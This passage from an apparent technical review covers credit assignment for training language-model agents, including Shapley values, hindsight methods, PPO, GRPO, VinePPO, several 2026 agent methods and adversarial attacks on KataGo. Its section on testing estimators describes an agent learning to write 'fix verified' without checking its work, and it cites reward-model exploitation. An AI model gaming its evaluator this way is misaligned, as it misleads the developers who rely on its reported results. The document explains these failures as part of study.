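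Developers can ensure both by tossing a coin to decide whether the agent verifies each task. Verified tasks would then succeed 72.5% of the time and unverified ones 60%, which gives the correct difference of 12.5 percentage points even if nobody records difficulty. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 113 tasks in each group.

### When the log cannot settle the sign

Without a rerun or the two conditions above, a log may not be enough to determine even the sign of the credit. Zhang proves this second result with the pair of identical logs mentioned earlier.

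To make his construction concrete, suppose a database hangs in half of an agent's runs. The agent restarts it whenever it hangs and leaves it alone otherwise. The log records whether the agent restarted the database but not whether it had hung, and every run succeeds. Two different worlds fit this log:

| | Database had hung | Database was healthy | Average effect of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
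| What happens in both worlds | Agent restarts it and succeeds | Agent leaves it alone and succeeds | |
| World 1, if the agent had done the opposite | Failure | Success | +½ |
| World 2, if the agent had done the opposite | Success | Failure | −½ |

In world 1, a hung database ruins the task unless the agent restarts it, and restarting a healthy one is harmless. In world 2, a hung database recovers by itself, but restarting a healthy one destroys its data. The two worlds differ only in the results of choices the agent never made, so logging more of the same runs wouldn't help tell them apart.

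These results establish when credit is measurable, but Zhang acknowledges they don't show that any existing method meets those conditions. He read 42 credit assignment papers in full and found that only 10 proposed mechanisms that explicitly address hidden state. That count is approximate, because the two people who classified the papers disagreed on 9 of the 42.

### What developers have to restore

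For a mathematical solution, returning to an earlier state usually means giving the model the text so far. For an agent with tools, the text is only part of the state. Zhang distinguishes three ways of returning to an earlier point:

| Method | What may still differ |
|---|---|
| Give the model the transcript again | The model's internal state, files, running programs and outside services |
| Resume the model's exact internal state | Files, running programs and outside services |
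| Restore a snapshot of the environment | Anything outside the snapshot, including the model's internal state unless developers restore that too |

The model's internal state includes stored intermediate results from processing the text and the state of the random number generator that selects tokens. Zhang cites a 2026 paper by Matteson showing that feeding the text back in can add noise to credit estimates for individual tokens.

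In a software repair, the snapshot should include unsaved changes, installed packages, running programs, databases and any notes the agent keeps between turns. For websites and remote services, developers can record the replies the agent received and play them back, but an alternative action may send a request that has no recorded reply. Restoring the snapshot also can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

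Zhang recommends measuring the remaining noise by repeating runs that should be identical. If a developer runs the same choice twice from each of several hundred snapshots, the first and second runs should succeed equally often. If the second runs do clearly better, something has probably carried over from the first runs, such as a downloaded package.

Restoring an environment takes seconds to minutes, so 46 pairs of runs for a single subtask could need more than an hour of resets on one machine, plus the time for the runs themselves. This is practical for a sample of important choices but not for each of 64 turns. Zhang suggests running faster methods on the same sample to see how far their credit differs from the credit from exact reruns.

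### Several subtasks behind one result

Even with perfect reruns, developers have to decide how to divide credit among subtasks that contribute to the same result. Suppose an agent finds the cause of a bug by both reading the crash log and testing older versions of the program, when either alone would be enough.

A subtask's *leave-one-out credit* is the result with every subtask minus the result without that one. Here it gives each subtask 0, because the other would have been enough. Crediting subtasks in order of completion gives the first 1 and the second 0. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, averages what a subtask adds over every possible order, and gives each subtask ½.

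Now suppose the bug needs changes in two files, and neither change works alone. Leave-one-out credit gives each change 1, so the credits total 2 for a result worth 1. Credit in order gives the first change 0 and the second 1. The Shapley value of each change is again ½.

| Rule | Either subtask is enough | Both subtasks are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| In order of completion | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
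| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

In-order credit assumes that the agent does nothing after the subtask being credited. Value differences also credit subtasks in order, but they account for what the agent will probably do next. If the agent always changes both files correctly, the value is 1 from the start and neither change earns credit. If it makes each change correctly half the time, independently, the value rises from 0.25 to 0.50 to 1 as it makes them, so the changes earn +0.25 and +0.50.

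For n subtasks, the Shapley value of subtask i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other subtasks, |S| is the number of subtasks in S, and v(S) is the expected result when the agent completes only the subtasks in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the subtasks in S come before i. With two subtasks, both shares are ½. If either subtask alone is enough to succeed, the first one's credit is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½.

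Zhang lists three properties of the Shapley value: the credits add up to the result, subtasks that contribute equally get equal credit, and a subtask that contributes nothing gets none. The standard proof that the Shapley value is the only rule that fits also requires a fourth property, that when two results are added together, each subtask's credit for the total is the sum of its credits for the two results.

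The amount of computation grows quickly because the formula uses v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets. Three subtasks have 8 sets, ten have 1,024, and 64 tool calls have about 18 billion billion. Each set also takes many runs if success depends partly on chance. SCAR, a method for crediting segments of a language model's reasoning, samples the sets instead. If results involve no chance and no subtask ever does harm, 100 random orders keep each credit's standard error at or below 0.05. With 64 tool calls, those 100 orders still take about 6,300 runs.

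Omitting a subtask also has no clear meaning when later work depends on it. An agent can't patch a function it never found. C3, a leave-one-out method for language agents, replaces the omitted turn with a default action and generally uses a language model to estimate what would have followed. Zhang notes that a different default or a different model changes the quantity being estimated, so the result is only a model's estimate unless someone checks it against real reruns.

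The Shapley value is useful for dividing a fixed reward, but it can't show whether a subtask is redundant, because it gives each subtask ½ in both examples. Leave-one-out credit is better for deciding what to cut. A credit of 0 means the agent could have skipped that one subtask, though it might not have been able to skip every subtask with a credit of 0 at once.

### Working backwards from the result

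All these methods estimate what result would follow from an action. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) instead estimates how likely the agent was to have taken the action, given the result. If the action is more common in successful runs than in runs overall, it probably helped.

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy chooses a in state s, and let h(a | s, z) be the probability that it chose a, given that the result was z. By Bayes' rule,

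h(a | s, z) / π(a | s) = P(z | s, a) / P(z | s)

The ratio is 1 if the action doesn't change the chance of that result, above 1 if the action raises it, and below 1 if the action lowers it.

In the earlier repair example, the agent chose a debugger and a text search equally often. The debugger had an action value of 0.82 and the text search had 0.58, for an average of 0.70.

| Choice | Share of all runs | Share of successful runs | Ratio | Ratio × 0.70 |
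|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugger | 0.50 | 0.586 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Text search | 0.50 | 0.414 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

The last column gives the two action values again, so exact hindsight probabilities contain the same information as exact values when the only reward is a pass or fail at the end. But a hindsight model learns to predict which action the agent took, which may be easier than predicting results if there are few actions.

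The credit for a single run does change. Harutyunyan and colleagues' version for final results uses

credit = [1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, R)] × R

A successful run with the debugger earns +0.15, and a successful run with the text search earns −0.21. Failed runs earn 0. The averages are +0.12 for the debugger and −0.12 for the text search, which are the correct advantages. A lucky success with the worse method gets negative credit, whereas using the change in value alone would have given it positive credit.

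This formula is valid only if every result that the policy can produce is possible after every action. Suppose a third option always leads to failure. Its advantage is strongly negative, but the formula assigns it 0 credit in every run because R is always 0. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) reports that this version is biased in many relevant tasks.

A second version uses later states instead of the final result, and requires only that the policy sometimes takes the action. It weights each later reward by how much the action changed the chance of reaching the state where that reward occurred, so rewards that the action didn't affect don't count toward the action's advantage.

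Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on small artificial problems. In one, only the first choice mattered, but the states that followed looked identical until the end. Bootstrapping from those states failed because their estimates averaged over both choices. Learning from full results worked, but less well when the researchers added random rewards along the way. The version based on later states performed best with this noise. In another problem, where the program couldn't distinguish between two states, that version lost its advantage, while the version based on results still helped.

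*Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out that the hindsight probabilities are usually unknown in practice, so a model has to estimate them. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the estimation as ordinary supervised learning, but leaves open how to do it efficiently with limited data.

### Crediting rewards instead of states

Meulemans and colleagues found a serious weakness in the version based on later states. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the later state reveals which actions the agent took. Each of those actions then has a hindsight probability of 1, so all of them appear necessary. The researchers prove that the method then reduces to crediting every action with the total reward that followed it.

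Language agents are an extreme case, because their state normally includes a transcript of everything they have done. A hindsight model given the full transcript of a successful repair can identify every command the agent ran, including the useless ones.

The researchers' alternative, *Counterfactual Contribution Analysis*, measures how much an action changed the chance of getting the reward, whichever state it came in. For a rewarding outcome u that can occur once, the contribution is

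w(s, a, u) = P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1 = h(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

For the debugger and a successful repair, w is +0.17. For a useless command that doesn't affect the chance of success, it is 0.

They tested this on a simple task in which an agent can pick up a key at the start, then collects apples with random rewards, and finally opens a door to a treasure if it has the key. With 100 steps between key and door, their method learned to fetch the key in fewer attempts than any alternative, including learned action values. Hindsight credit based on states did little better than crediting every action with all later rewards. The state records whether the agent has the key, so the state-based method credited picking up the key even for the apple rewards.

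The method depends on how developers describe the outcome. In one variation, the treasure was worth the same as one kind of apple. The version that identified outcomes by their reward could no longer distinguish the two and performed worse, while a version that learned features of the rewarding object still worked.

Much of the method's benefit in these experiments comes from separating many rewards, but a repair with a single pass or fail at the end has only one. With exact probabilities, the average credit is again Q(s, a) − V(s). The method could help more if developers recorded the results of 20 tests separately, since each command would then get credit only for the tests it affected.

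Meulemans and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased when the contributions are exact and the description of the outcome contains everything needed to predict the reward. Learned contributions can be biased. They also change with the policy, so the model that estimates them needs fresh runs, and when success is rare, few of those runs contain a reward. The researchers tested the method on tasks with only a few possible actions at each step, while a software agent can write any command.

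Working backwards from the result doesn't remove confounding either. Meulemans and colleagues relate their contributions to the effects of intervening on an action, but that interpretation fails if the state omits something that influenced both the choice and the result. In the verification example, the agent verifies 45% of all tasks but only 36% of the successful ones. If the state omits difficulty, the contribution of verification to success is 0.36 / 0.45 − 1, or about −0.19. Multiplied by the overall success rate of 0.68, this gives −0.13, the same wrong credit as before.

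## Using the credit to train and guide language models

Developers can use value estimates to train a language model, adjusting its weights so that it more often makes choices that received high credit. They can also use the estimates during search to decide which partial solutions the model should continue, without changing its weights.

### Weighting a training update

Training with credit takes four steps:

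1. The model attempts a task, and the program records every token and the measured outcome.
2. The estimator predicts the outcome before and after each subtask.
3. The program gives every token in a subtask that subtask's credit.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely.

The adjustment is called a *policy-gradient* update:

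θ ← θ + η Σₜ Âₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ is the set of weights, η is the learning rate, aₜ is token t, and Âₜ is the credit of the subtask that contains it. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction of change in the weights that raises the token's probability fastest. The sign of the credit determines whether the update raises or lowers that probability, and its magnitude scales the size of the update.

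Suppose the repair agent's choice between a debugger and a text search depended on just two weights, one for each option, and both options started at a probability of 0.50. With η = 1, a run that uses the debugger and receives a credit of +0.12 raises the debugger's probability to 0.53. A run that uses the text search and receives a credit of −0.12 has the same effect.

Most training programs also limit how far one batch of attempts can move the model. In *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), each token contributes

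min(ρₜ Âₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ)

where ρₜ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, a token with positive credit stops pushing the weights once its probability has risen by 20%. PPO normally computes Âₜ from a value network that learns alongside the language model.

### One score for the whole attempt

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the value network. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and every token of attempt i gets

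Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's results) / standard deviation of the group's results

If two of eight repairs pass the tests, every token in the passing attempts gets +1.73 and every token in the failing ones gets −0.58. Writing a good reproduction script in a failing attempt therefore gets the same −0.58 as choosing the wrong function.

In GRPO, the mean result of a group of attempts estimates V(s₀), the value at the start of the task. GRPO doesn't estimate the value of any later state, so its credit reflects whether an attempt went better than usual but doesn't identify which steps made the difference. When all eight attempts in a group fail, every token gets a credit of 0. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, this happens in about 66% of groups, and the agent learns nothing from them.

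GRPO is simple and uses less memory because it doesn't train a value network. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, a value network of the same size takes another 112 GB of memory during training.

### Choosing which partial solutions to continue

As in the searches described earlier, the model writes a few next steps for each partial solution, and the program keeps the resulting partial solutions that the estimator scores highest. It should rank them by value rather than by credit. Suppose one step lowers a partial solution's value from 0.80 to 0.75, and another raises a different solution's value from 0.20 to 0.40. The second step earns more credit, but the first solution is still much more likely to succeed. The two rankings agree only when the steps start from the same partial solution. *Rewarding Progress* combined the two by adding a bonus for progress to the value.

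Developers can also use the estimates to abandon a run early. In the original repair example, the agent settles on a wrong function in 37.5% of runs, and only 10% of those runs pass. Suppose the agent settles on a function halfway through each run. If every run continues to the end, each successful repair takes 1.67 runs on average. If the program drops every run that has settled on a wrong function, each successful repair takes the equivalent of 1.44 full runs, which is 13% less.

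That figure assumes accurate estimates. If a program stops good runs by mistake, it gets no final outcomes from them, so it can't correct its estimates. AlphaGo Zero had the same problem when it resigned games, so it played a random 10% of games to the end. The same solution would work here.

### Early comparisons of step and outcome feedback

Two early studies used human step labels to compare feedback on results with feedback on steps. One of them, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022), used school-level problems. Training on final answers alone led to about as many correct answers as training on human-checked steps, but getting correct reasoning as well required either step feedback or a reward model that imitated it. The best system cut reasoning errors among solutions with correct answers to 3.4%, from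 14.0% in earlier work.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to harder competition problems. A reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution from 1,860 candidates for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training sets, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller comparison that controlled for this.

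Neither study tested credit as a change in predicted outcome. The human labelers marked whether a step was correct, and OpenAI's outcome model scored only finished solutions.

### Testing PPO's value networks

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested whether the value networks in PPO give useful credit. They trained two language models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems. They estimated the true value of each partial solution by running 256 continuations from each step, with a standard error of at most 0.03.

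One of their problems asks for a/b when (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is purely imaginary. The model starts with a 40% chance of solving it, and that chance doesn't change when it says it will expand the product. Once it has written the correct expansion, it always succeeds. The expansion therefore earns a credit of 0.6, and every other step earns 0. Most of the steps the researchers sampled likewise had little or no effect on the chance of success.

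The value networks explained 70% to 90% of the variance in results, which would usually indicate that they were well trained. But the network for the larger model on MATH was off by 0.11 on average and sometimes gave high values to nearly hopeless states. The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the network gave its highest value to the best one. For most of the training, it did so only slightly more often than the 20% expected from guessing.

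A network can predict outcomes well without being able to rank the possible next steps. Suppose half the problems have a value of 0.95 and the other half 0.05, with only tiny differences between the possible next steps in each problem. A network that recognized only the difficulty of the problem would explain 81% of the variance in outcomes, but it would give every step in a problem the same value.

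Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that memorization is also involved, because the network's errors grew as a solution went on. Early steps resemble ones from training, so a network can rely on memory, but later steps vary more.

### What fresh continuations gained

VinePPO estimates values by sampling continuations instead of using a value network. At each reasoning step, the current model finishes the solution nine times, and the share of correct answers is the value estimate. A step's credit is the change in this estimate over the step, and every token in the step gets the same credit. VinePPO uses the continuations only for these estimates and doesn't train the model on them directly.

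With only nine continuations, the estimates were off by 0.03 on average, presumably because most states were close to certain success or failure. They were also far more reliable than the network for picking the best of five next steps.

The resulting accuracies were:

| Training method | GSM8K, 1.1B | MATH, 1.1B | GSM8K, 7B | MATH, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.6% | 17.8% | 74.8% | 36.4% |
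| PPO with a value network | 50.1% | 18.1% | 78.9% | 42.8% |
| VinePPO | 53.4% | 23.0% | 80.1% | 46.0% |

VinePPO used PPO's settings unchanged, so the difference in their results comes from the value estimates. Even with a single continuation per step, which makes each estimate either 0 or 1, the smaller model reached 19.9% accuracy on MATH, compared with 18.1% under PPO. With three continuations, it reached 21.2%.

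All the methods trained on 64 attempts per question, but VinePPO also had to generate the continuations. This made each update up to twice as slow for the larger model and up to five times as slow for the smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH 1.5 times faster with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller one, because it needed far fewer updates.

PPO also beat GRPO in every comparison, by 6.4 points for the larger model on MATH. PPO's value network could barely rank next steps, but it was still more useful than GRPO's single score for the whole attempt. The results are therefore evidence that PPO usually trains value networks poorly, but not that developers should stop estimating values.

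Continuations would be much less practical in a 64-turn software repair, where the program also has to restore the files and running programs for each one.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step scores and ByteDance kept a value network

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO and final results. The *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) lists process reward models and tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons for dropping process reward models:

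1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Labels from models weren't good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. The language model learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this costs more computation and complicates the process.

The report acknowledges that such models help rank finished answers and guide search, but concludes that their benefit in large-scale training didn't justify the overhead.

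The second reason doesn't apply to an estimator trained on measured outcomes, since nobody has to judge the steps. The first matters less, because an estimator can give a value after any token. Exploitation and cost remain problems.

Tree search failed for different reasons. A language model has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves, so DeepSeek capped how far the search could expand each state, and the model then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a value model, which was hard to train well, so DeepSeek couldn't reproduce AlphaGo's cycle of better estimates improving the search and the improved search producing better estimates.

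Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance had more success with value networks. In *VAPO*, they trained a 32-billion-parameter language model and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Ordinary PPO scored 5. Their version of PPO, which also has a value network, scored 60, compared with 50 for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, on the same base model.

Three of their changes concern value estimates:

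- They trained the value network on results from a fixed policy before they began to change the policy. Without this, the score was 11.
- They trained the value network on final results, with λ = 1, and used a lower λ only for the credit. Without this, the score was 33.
- They brought λ closer to 1 for longer answers, using 1 − 1/(0.05 × length). This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Without this, the score was 45.

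The last change addresses the weakness of a fixed λ described earlier. Together, the three changes suggest that some failures of value networks come from poor training and can be fixed. But VAPO also includes other changes, some borrowed from DAPO, so its 10-point lead doesn't measure the benefit of a value network. A competition score also can't show whether the network learned to rank alternative steps.

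### Is learning from outcomes harder in principle?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares learning from one score for a whole attempt with learning from a score for every step. It proves that, under a *coverage* condition, learning from the single score needs at most polynomially more data in the number of steps. If the gap were exponential, long tasks would be impractical to learn from outcomes alone.

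Coverage means that the training data include the states and choices a good policy would reach often enough. Formally, for every state and choice, the frequency under the good policy divided by the frequency in the data must stay below some constant.

This condition is hard for language models to meet. Suppose the policy that collected the data makes the right choice 90% of the time at each of 64 turns, while a perfect policy always does. If many routes lead to the same states, the ratio can be as low as 1/0.9, or 1.11. But if the state includes the whole transcript, only one route leads to each state, and the ratio reaches 1/0.9⁶⁴, or about 850, by the last turn. If the policy is right only 50% of the time at each turn, the ratio reaches 2⁶⁴. The merged logic puzzles described earlier also fail the condition, because a program that guesses almost never makes all the right choices.

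The theorem also covers only the amount of data needed, not the computation, and a polynomial factor can be large. For 64 steps, even a quadratic factor is 4,096. The theorem doesn't show how to collect data with enough successes. Its step rewards only divide up the final score, whereas human labels can add information, such as a mark against faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

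Jia and colleagues also prove that the exact advantage of any policy can serve as the step reward. This agrees with the shaping theorem, since the learner's total reward then differs from the final result only by a constant. They conclude that step feedback probably does better in experiments because of weaknesses in current training methods. VinePPO's gains are consistent with this, because it learned more from the same final results by estimating values better.

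### Credit for agents with many turns

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), an early design for agents that act over many turns, trains them at two levels, turns and tokens. A value network learns to predict the outcome after each complete turn. Its estimate is the reward for the tokens within that turn, so the token-level task is only one turn long. The researchers report that, on text games and a simulated shop, ArCHer needed about 100 times fewer samples than existing methods.

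Five methods from 2026 also give credit turn by turn, but none of them trains a value network.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures progress directly. Its agents carry out requests in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications, where automatic checks determine whether they have succeeded. ProCredit reruns the checks after every turn and bases the reward on the change in the share that pass. If a user asks the agent to move one alarm and switch off two others, an attempt that completes two of the three changes scores higher than one that only reads the list of alarms, whereas GRPO gives both the same score.

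The most informative comparison is between ProCredit and a version that adds the final share of passed checks to the result but gives every turn the same credit. At 4 billion parameters, that version completed 65.4% of tasks, compared with 71.5% for ProCredit and 66.3% for GRPO. ProCredit and that version had the same information about progress, so ProCredit's gain over it came from crediting progress to the right turns.

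Partial credit can score a plan that never succeeds above one that sometimes does. ProCredit gives 1.5 points for a complete success and up to 0.5 for progress alone. A plan that passes all three checks 20% of the time and none otherwise scores 0.30 on average, while a plan that always passes exactly two checks scores 0.33. Ma and colleagues show that partial credit doesn't change the best policy if the task is solvable, but an agent that is still learning may prefer the second plan. The method also needs checks that pass at different times. If every test in a repair passes only after the final patch, the method can't distinguish between the turns.

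Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use the known answer instead. They trained agents to answer questions that require long searches through documents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model computes how probable the correct answer is, given everything found so far. With d₀ as the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens at the start, plus a small constant, and dₖ as the same figure after k calls, the value is

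V = log(d₀ / dₖ)

A search that halves the gap from 4 to 2 receives a credit of log 2, or 0.69. Opening a page that then cuts the gap to 0.5 receives another 1.39, and repeating the search receives nothing. A search often helps only when the agent later opens a page, so each call also receives a share of the credit from the next two calls. Extending this window too far lowered accuracy to 28.9%, slightly below GRPO's 30.0%.

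This value measures how well the evidence points to the answer, not how likely the agent is to give it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits short, known answers and may not work for a patch that changes several files.

The other three methods look back from the result or compare attempts. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the hindsight ratio from the previous section. Its method, HCAPO, shows the model the successful outcome and has it estimate how probable each action was given that outcome. The exact ratio would divide this estimate by the action's probability before the outcome was known, but HCAPO divides it by the average hindsight score of all the actions in the attempt.

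That substitution can give a routine action more credit than a decisive one. Suppose a routine command has a probability of 0.95 with or without knowledge of the outcome, while knowing the outcome raises the probability of a decisive choice from 0.20 to 0.60. The true ratios are 1 and 3. HCAPO instead divides 0.95 and 0.60 by their average, 0.775, which gives the routine command 1.23 and the decisive choice 0.77 before further adjustments. The method's good results therefore don't confirm that it identifies the decisive actions.

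In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent summarizes its work whenever its context fills up and cites the turns that mattered. The program then compares citations across attempts at the same question. It increases the credit for turns cited only in successful attempts and the penalty for turns cited only in failed ones. *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) pools results across different tasks. Hand-written rules turn each state into a description of progress and each action into a general function, such as picking up the target object. The program keeps a running average of how well each function has worked at each stage of progress. This table of averages is a simple estimator trained on measured outcomes, though it involves no neural network.

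The table compares each 2026 method with the strongest comparable method in its paper, or with GRPO where that better isolates the effect of the credit. ALFWorld has household tasks in text, WebShop is a simulated shop, and BrowseComp-Plus has hard search questions. All figures are percentages of tasks completed or questions answered correctly.

| Method | Learned value estimator? | Benchmark and model size | Baseline | Result |
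|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCredit, Ma and colleagues | No | AppWorld, 4B | 67.5 (DAPO) | 71.5 |
| | | AppWorld, 35B | 78.5 (RLOO) | 78.7 |
| TRACE, Tao and colleagues | No | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | 30.0 (GRPO) | 35.6 |
| | | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | 36.4 (GRPO) | 42.6 |
| HCAPO, Tan and colleagues | No | ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6 (GRPO) | 91.4 |
| | | WebShop, 7B | 66.1 (GRPO) | 73.8 |
| Self-Credit, Yin and colleagues | No | BrowseComp-Plus, 8B | 32.1 (ECHO) | 40.6 |
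| | | BrowseComp-Plus, 32B | 41.4 (ECHO) | 47.0 |
| BLPO, Chen and colleagues | Table of averages | WebShop, 1.5B | 71.5 (HGPO) | 74.0 |

RLOO is closely related to GRPO. ECHO credits the turns the agent chose to keep in its memory. HGPO compares actions taken in similar situations across attempts.

### What the agent results show

Every method beat GRPO in its own researchers' tests, which is fair evidence that turn-level credit helps. But the results can't be used to rank the methods, because the training data differed. On BrowseComp-Plus, for example, Self-Credit scored 47.0 and TRACE scored 42.6, but Yin and colleagues trained Self-Credit on 747 of the benchmark's own questions and tested it on the other 83, while Tao and colleagues trained TRACE on synthetic questions. On an 83-question test, a 5.6-point lead also amounts to fewer than five questions.

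Self-Credit's 32B agent also averaged more turns per question than the GRPO agent (39 compared with 13), because only Self-Credit's agent could summarize its work and continue. A fairer baseline is SUPO, which also summarizes but gives every turn equal credit. SUPO averaged 41 turns and scored 36.9, compared with 33.3 for GRPO, so most of Self-Credit's lead over GRPO remains when SUPO is the baseline.

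The results for GiGPO, which compares actions taken from matching states in different attempts, show how much depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark and model size | Tested or reported by | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 7B | Tan and colleagues | 77.6 | 90.8 |
| WebShop, 7B | Tan and colleagues | 66.1 | 72.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 32B | Yin and colleagues | 33.3 | 38.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 8B | Yin and colleagues | 27.7 | 26.1 |
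| BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Tao and colleagues | 36.4 | 33.0 |
| AppWorld, 35B | Ma and colleagues | 75.0 | 57.0 |

GiGPO gained 13 points in a small simulated household, where agents often return to the same state, but usually did worse than GRPO elsewhere. It did worse on AppWorld mostly because it discounted later rewards, which trained the agent to stop too early. Without discounting, it scored 74.4. The main results for HCAPO and BLPO are on ALFWorld and WebShop, so their gains may not carry over to more varied tasks either.

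Reported baseline scores differ between papers, even on the same benchmark. Tan and colleagues list GiGPO at 72.8 on WebShop with a 7B model, while Chen and colleagues list it at 77.6 with the same base model, which is above HCAPO's 73.8. Both groups copied their figures from earlier papers. HCAPO's one-point lead over the lower GiGPO score is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method.

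These experiments provide only weak evidence about learned value networks, because PPO is the only method in them that has one. On ALFWorld with a 1.5B model, PPO scored 54.4 and GRPO scored 72.8. With a 7B model they scored about the same, with PPO slightly ahead in one paper and GRPO ahead in the other. None of the comparisons included VAPO's changes to how the value network learns.

A value network can also guide an agent's search on a new task, which most of the 2026 methods can't do. TRACE needs the correct answer, ProCredit needs the acceptance checks, and HCAPO and Self-Credit need a record of which attempts succeeded. This information is available in training but usually not when an agent starts on a new task. A value network can be used there because it has learned to predict the outcome from the state alone.

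## Testing the estimator and finding where it breaks

An estimator can predict the results of past runs accurately and still fail when developers train a policy against it. Training changes which states the policy reaches, and the estimator may be less accurate on the new ones.

Suppose the repair agent wrote "fix verified" in its notes in 20% of past runs, and only after a careful check. Those runs passed the hidden tests 90% of the time, and the others 52.5%. An estimator that relies on the note assigns a value of 0.90 to runs with it and 0.525 to runs without it, which is exactly right for the past runs. Writing the note then earns credit, so training teaches the agent to write it every time. If the agent checks its work no more often than before, the pass rate stays at 60% while the estimator predicts 90%. No test on the past runs could have revealed this error, because none of them had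 the note without the check.

### Why the top-scored option disappoints

Errors that average zero also lead to overestimates when a policy picks the step with the highest score. Suppose an agent has 16 possible next steps with the same true value, and the estimator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 16 such errors averages 1.77 standard deviations above zero, so the estimator overrates the top-scored step by about 0.18 on average. The average overestimate rises to about 0.25 with 100 options and 0.32 with 1,000.

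If the steps differ in true value, choosing by score also gains something real. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The top score among 16 options then divides as follows:

| Standard deviation of errors | Top score above the average | Real gain | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.050 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

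An estimator is therefore safe to choose by only if its errors are small compared with the real differences between the options.

A fixed estimator makes the same error every time the policy visits a state, so the error doesn't average out over many training updates as fresh noise would. Training keeps reinforcing the steps that lead to an overrated state. Errors also tend to be larger in states that the training records don't cover, and choosing by score draws the policy towards those states. If the error for one of the 16 options has a standard deviation of 0.3 while the others have 0.1, that option gets the top score more than a quarter of the time, instead of one time in 16.

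### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

Go provides the clearest evidence that a very strong program can badly misjudge states it rarely encounters. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned from self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, but it could query the network on any position and so predict KataGo's replies during its search.

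The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It lured KataGo into passing early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked early passes and trained another adversary, with about 14% of the computation that KataGo's own training had used. This one coaxed KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It also beat KataGo without the block on passing:

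| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's method from its game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

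KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical lost game and collapsed only near the end, often one move before the capture. Credit based on these estimates would have been almost useless, because the moves that built the ring would have received about 0 credit and nearly all the blame would have fallen on one late move, made when the game may already have been lost. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

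The adversary's results against KataGo show that an estimator can still overrate some states after an enormous amount of self-play, and that a learner can find those states. They don't show a policy exploiting its own estimator, because the adversary was trained to win games, not to raise KataGo's estimates.

### How far the defences helped

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when the network used only 32 simulations per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move.

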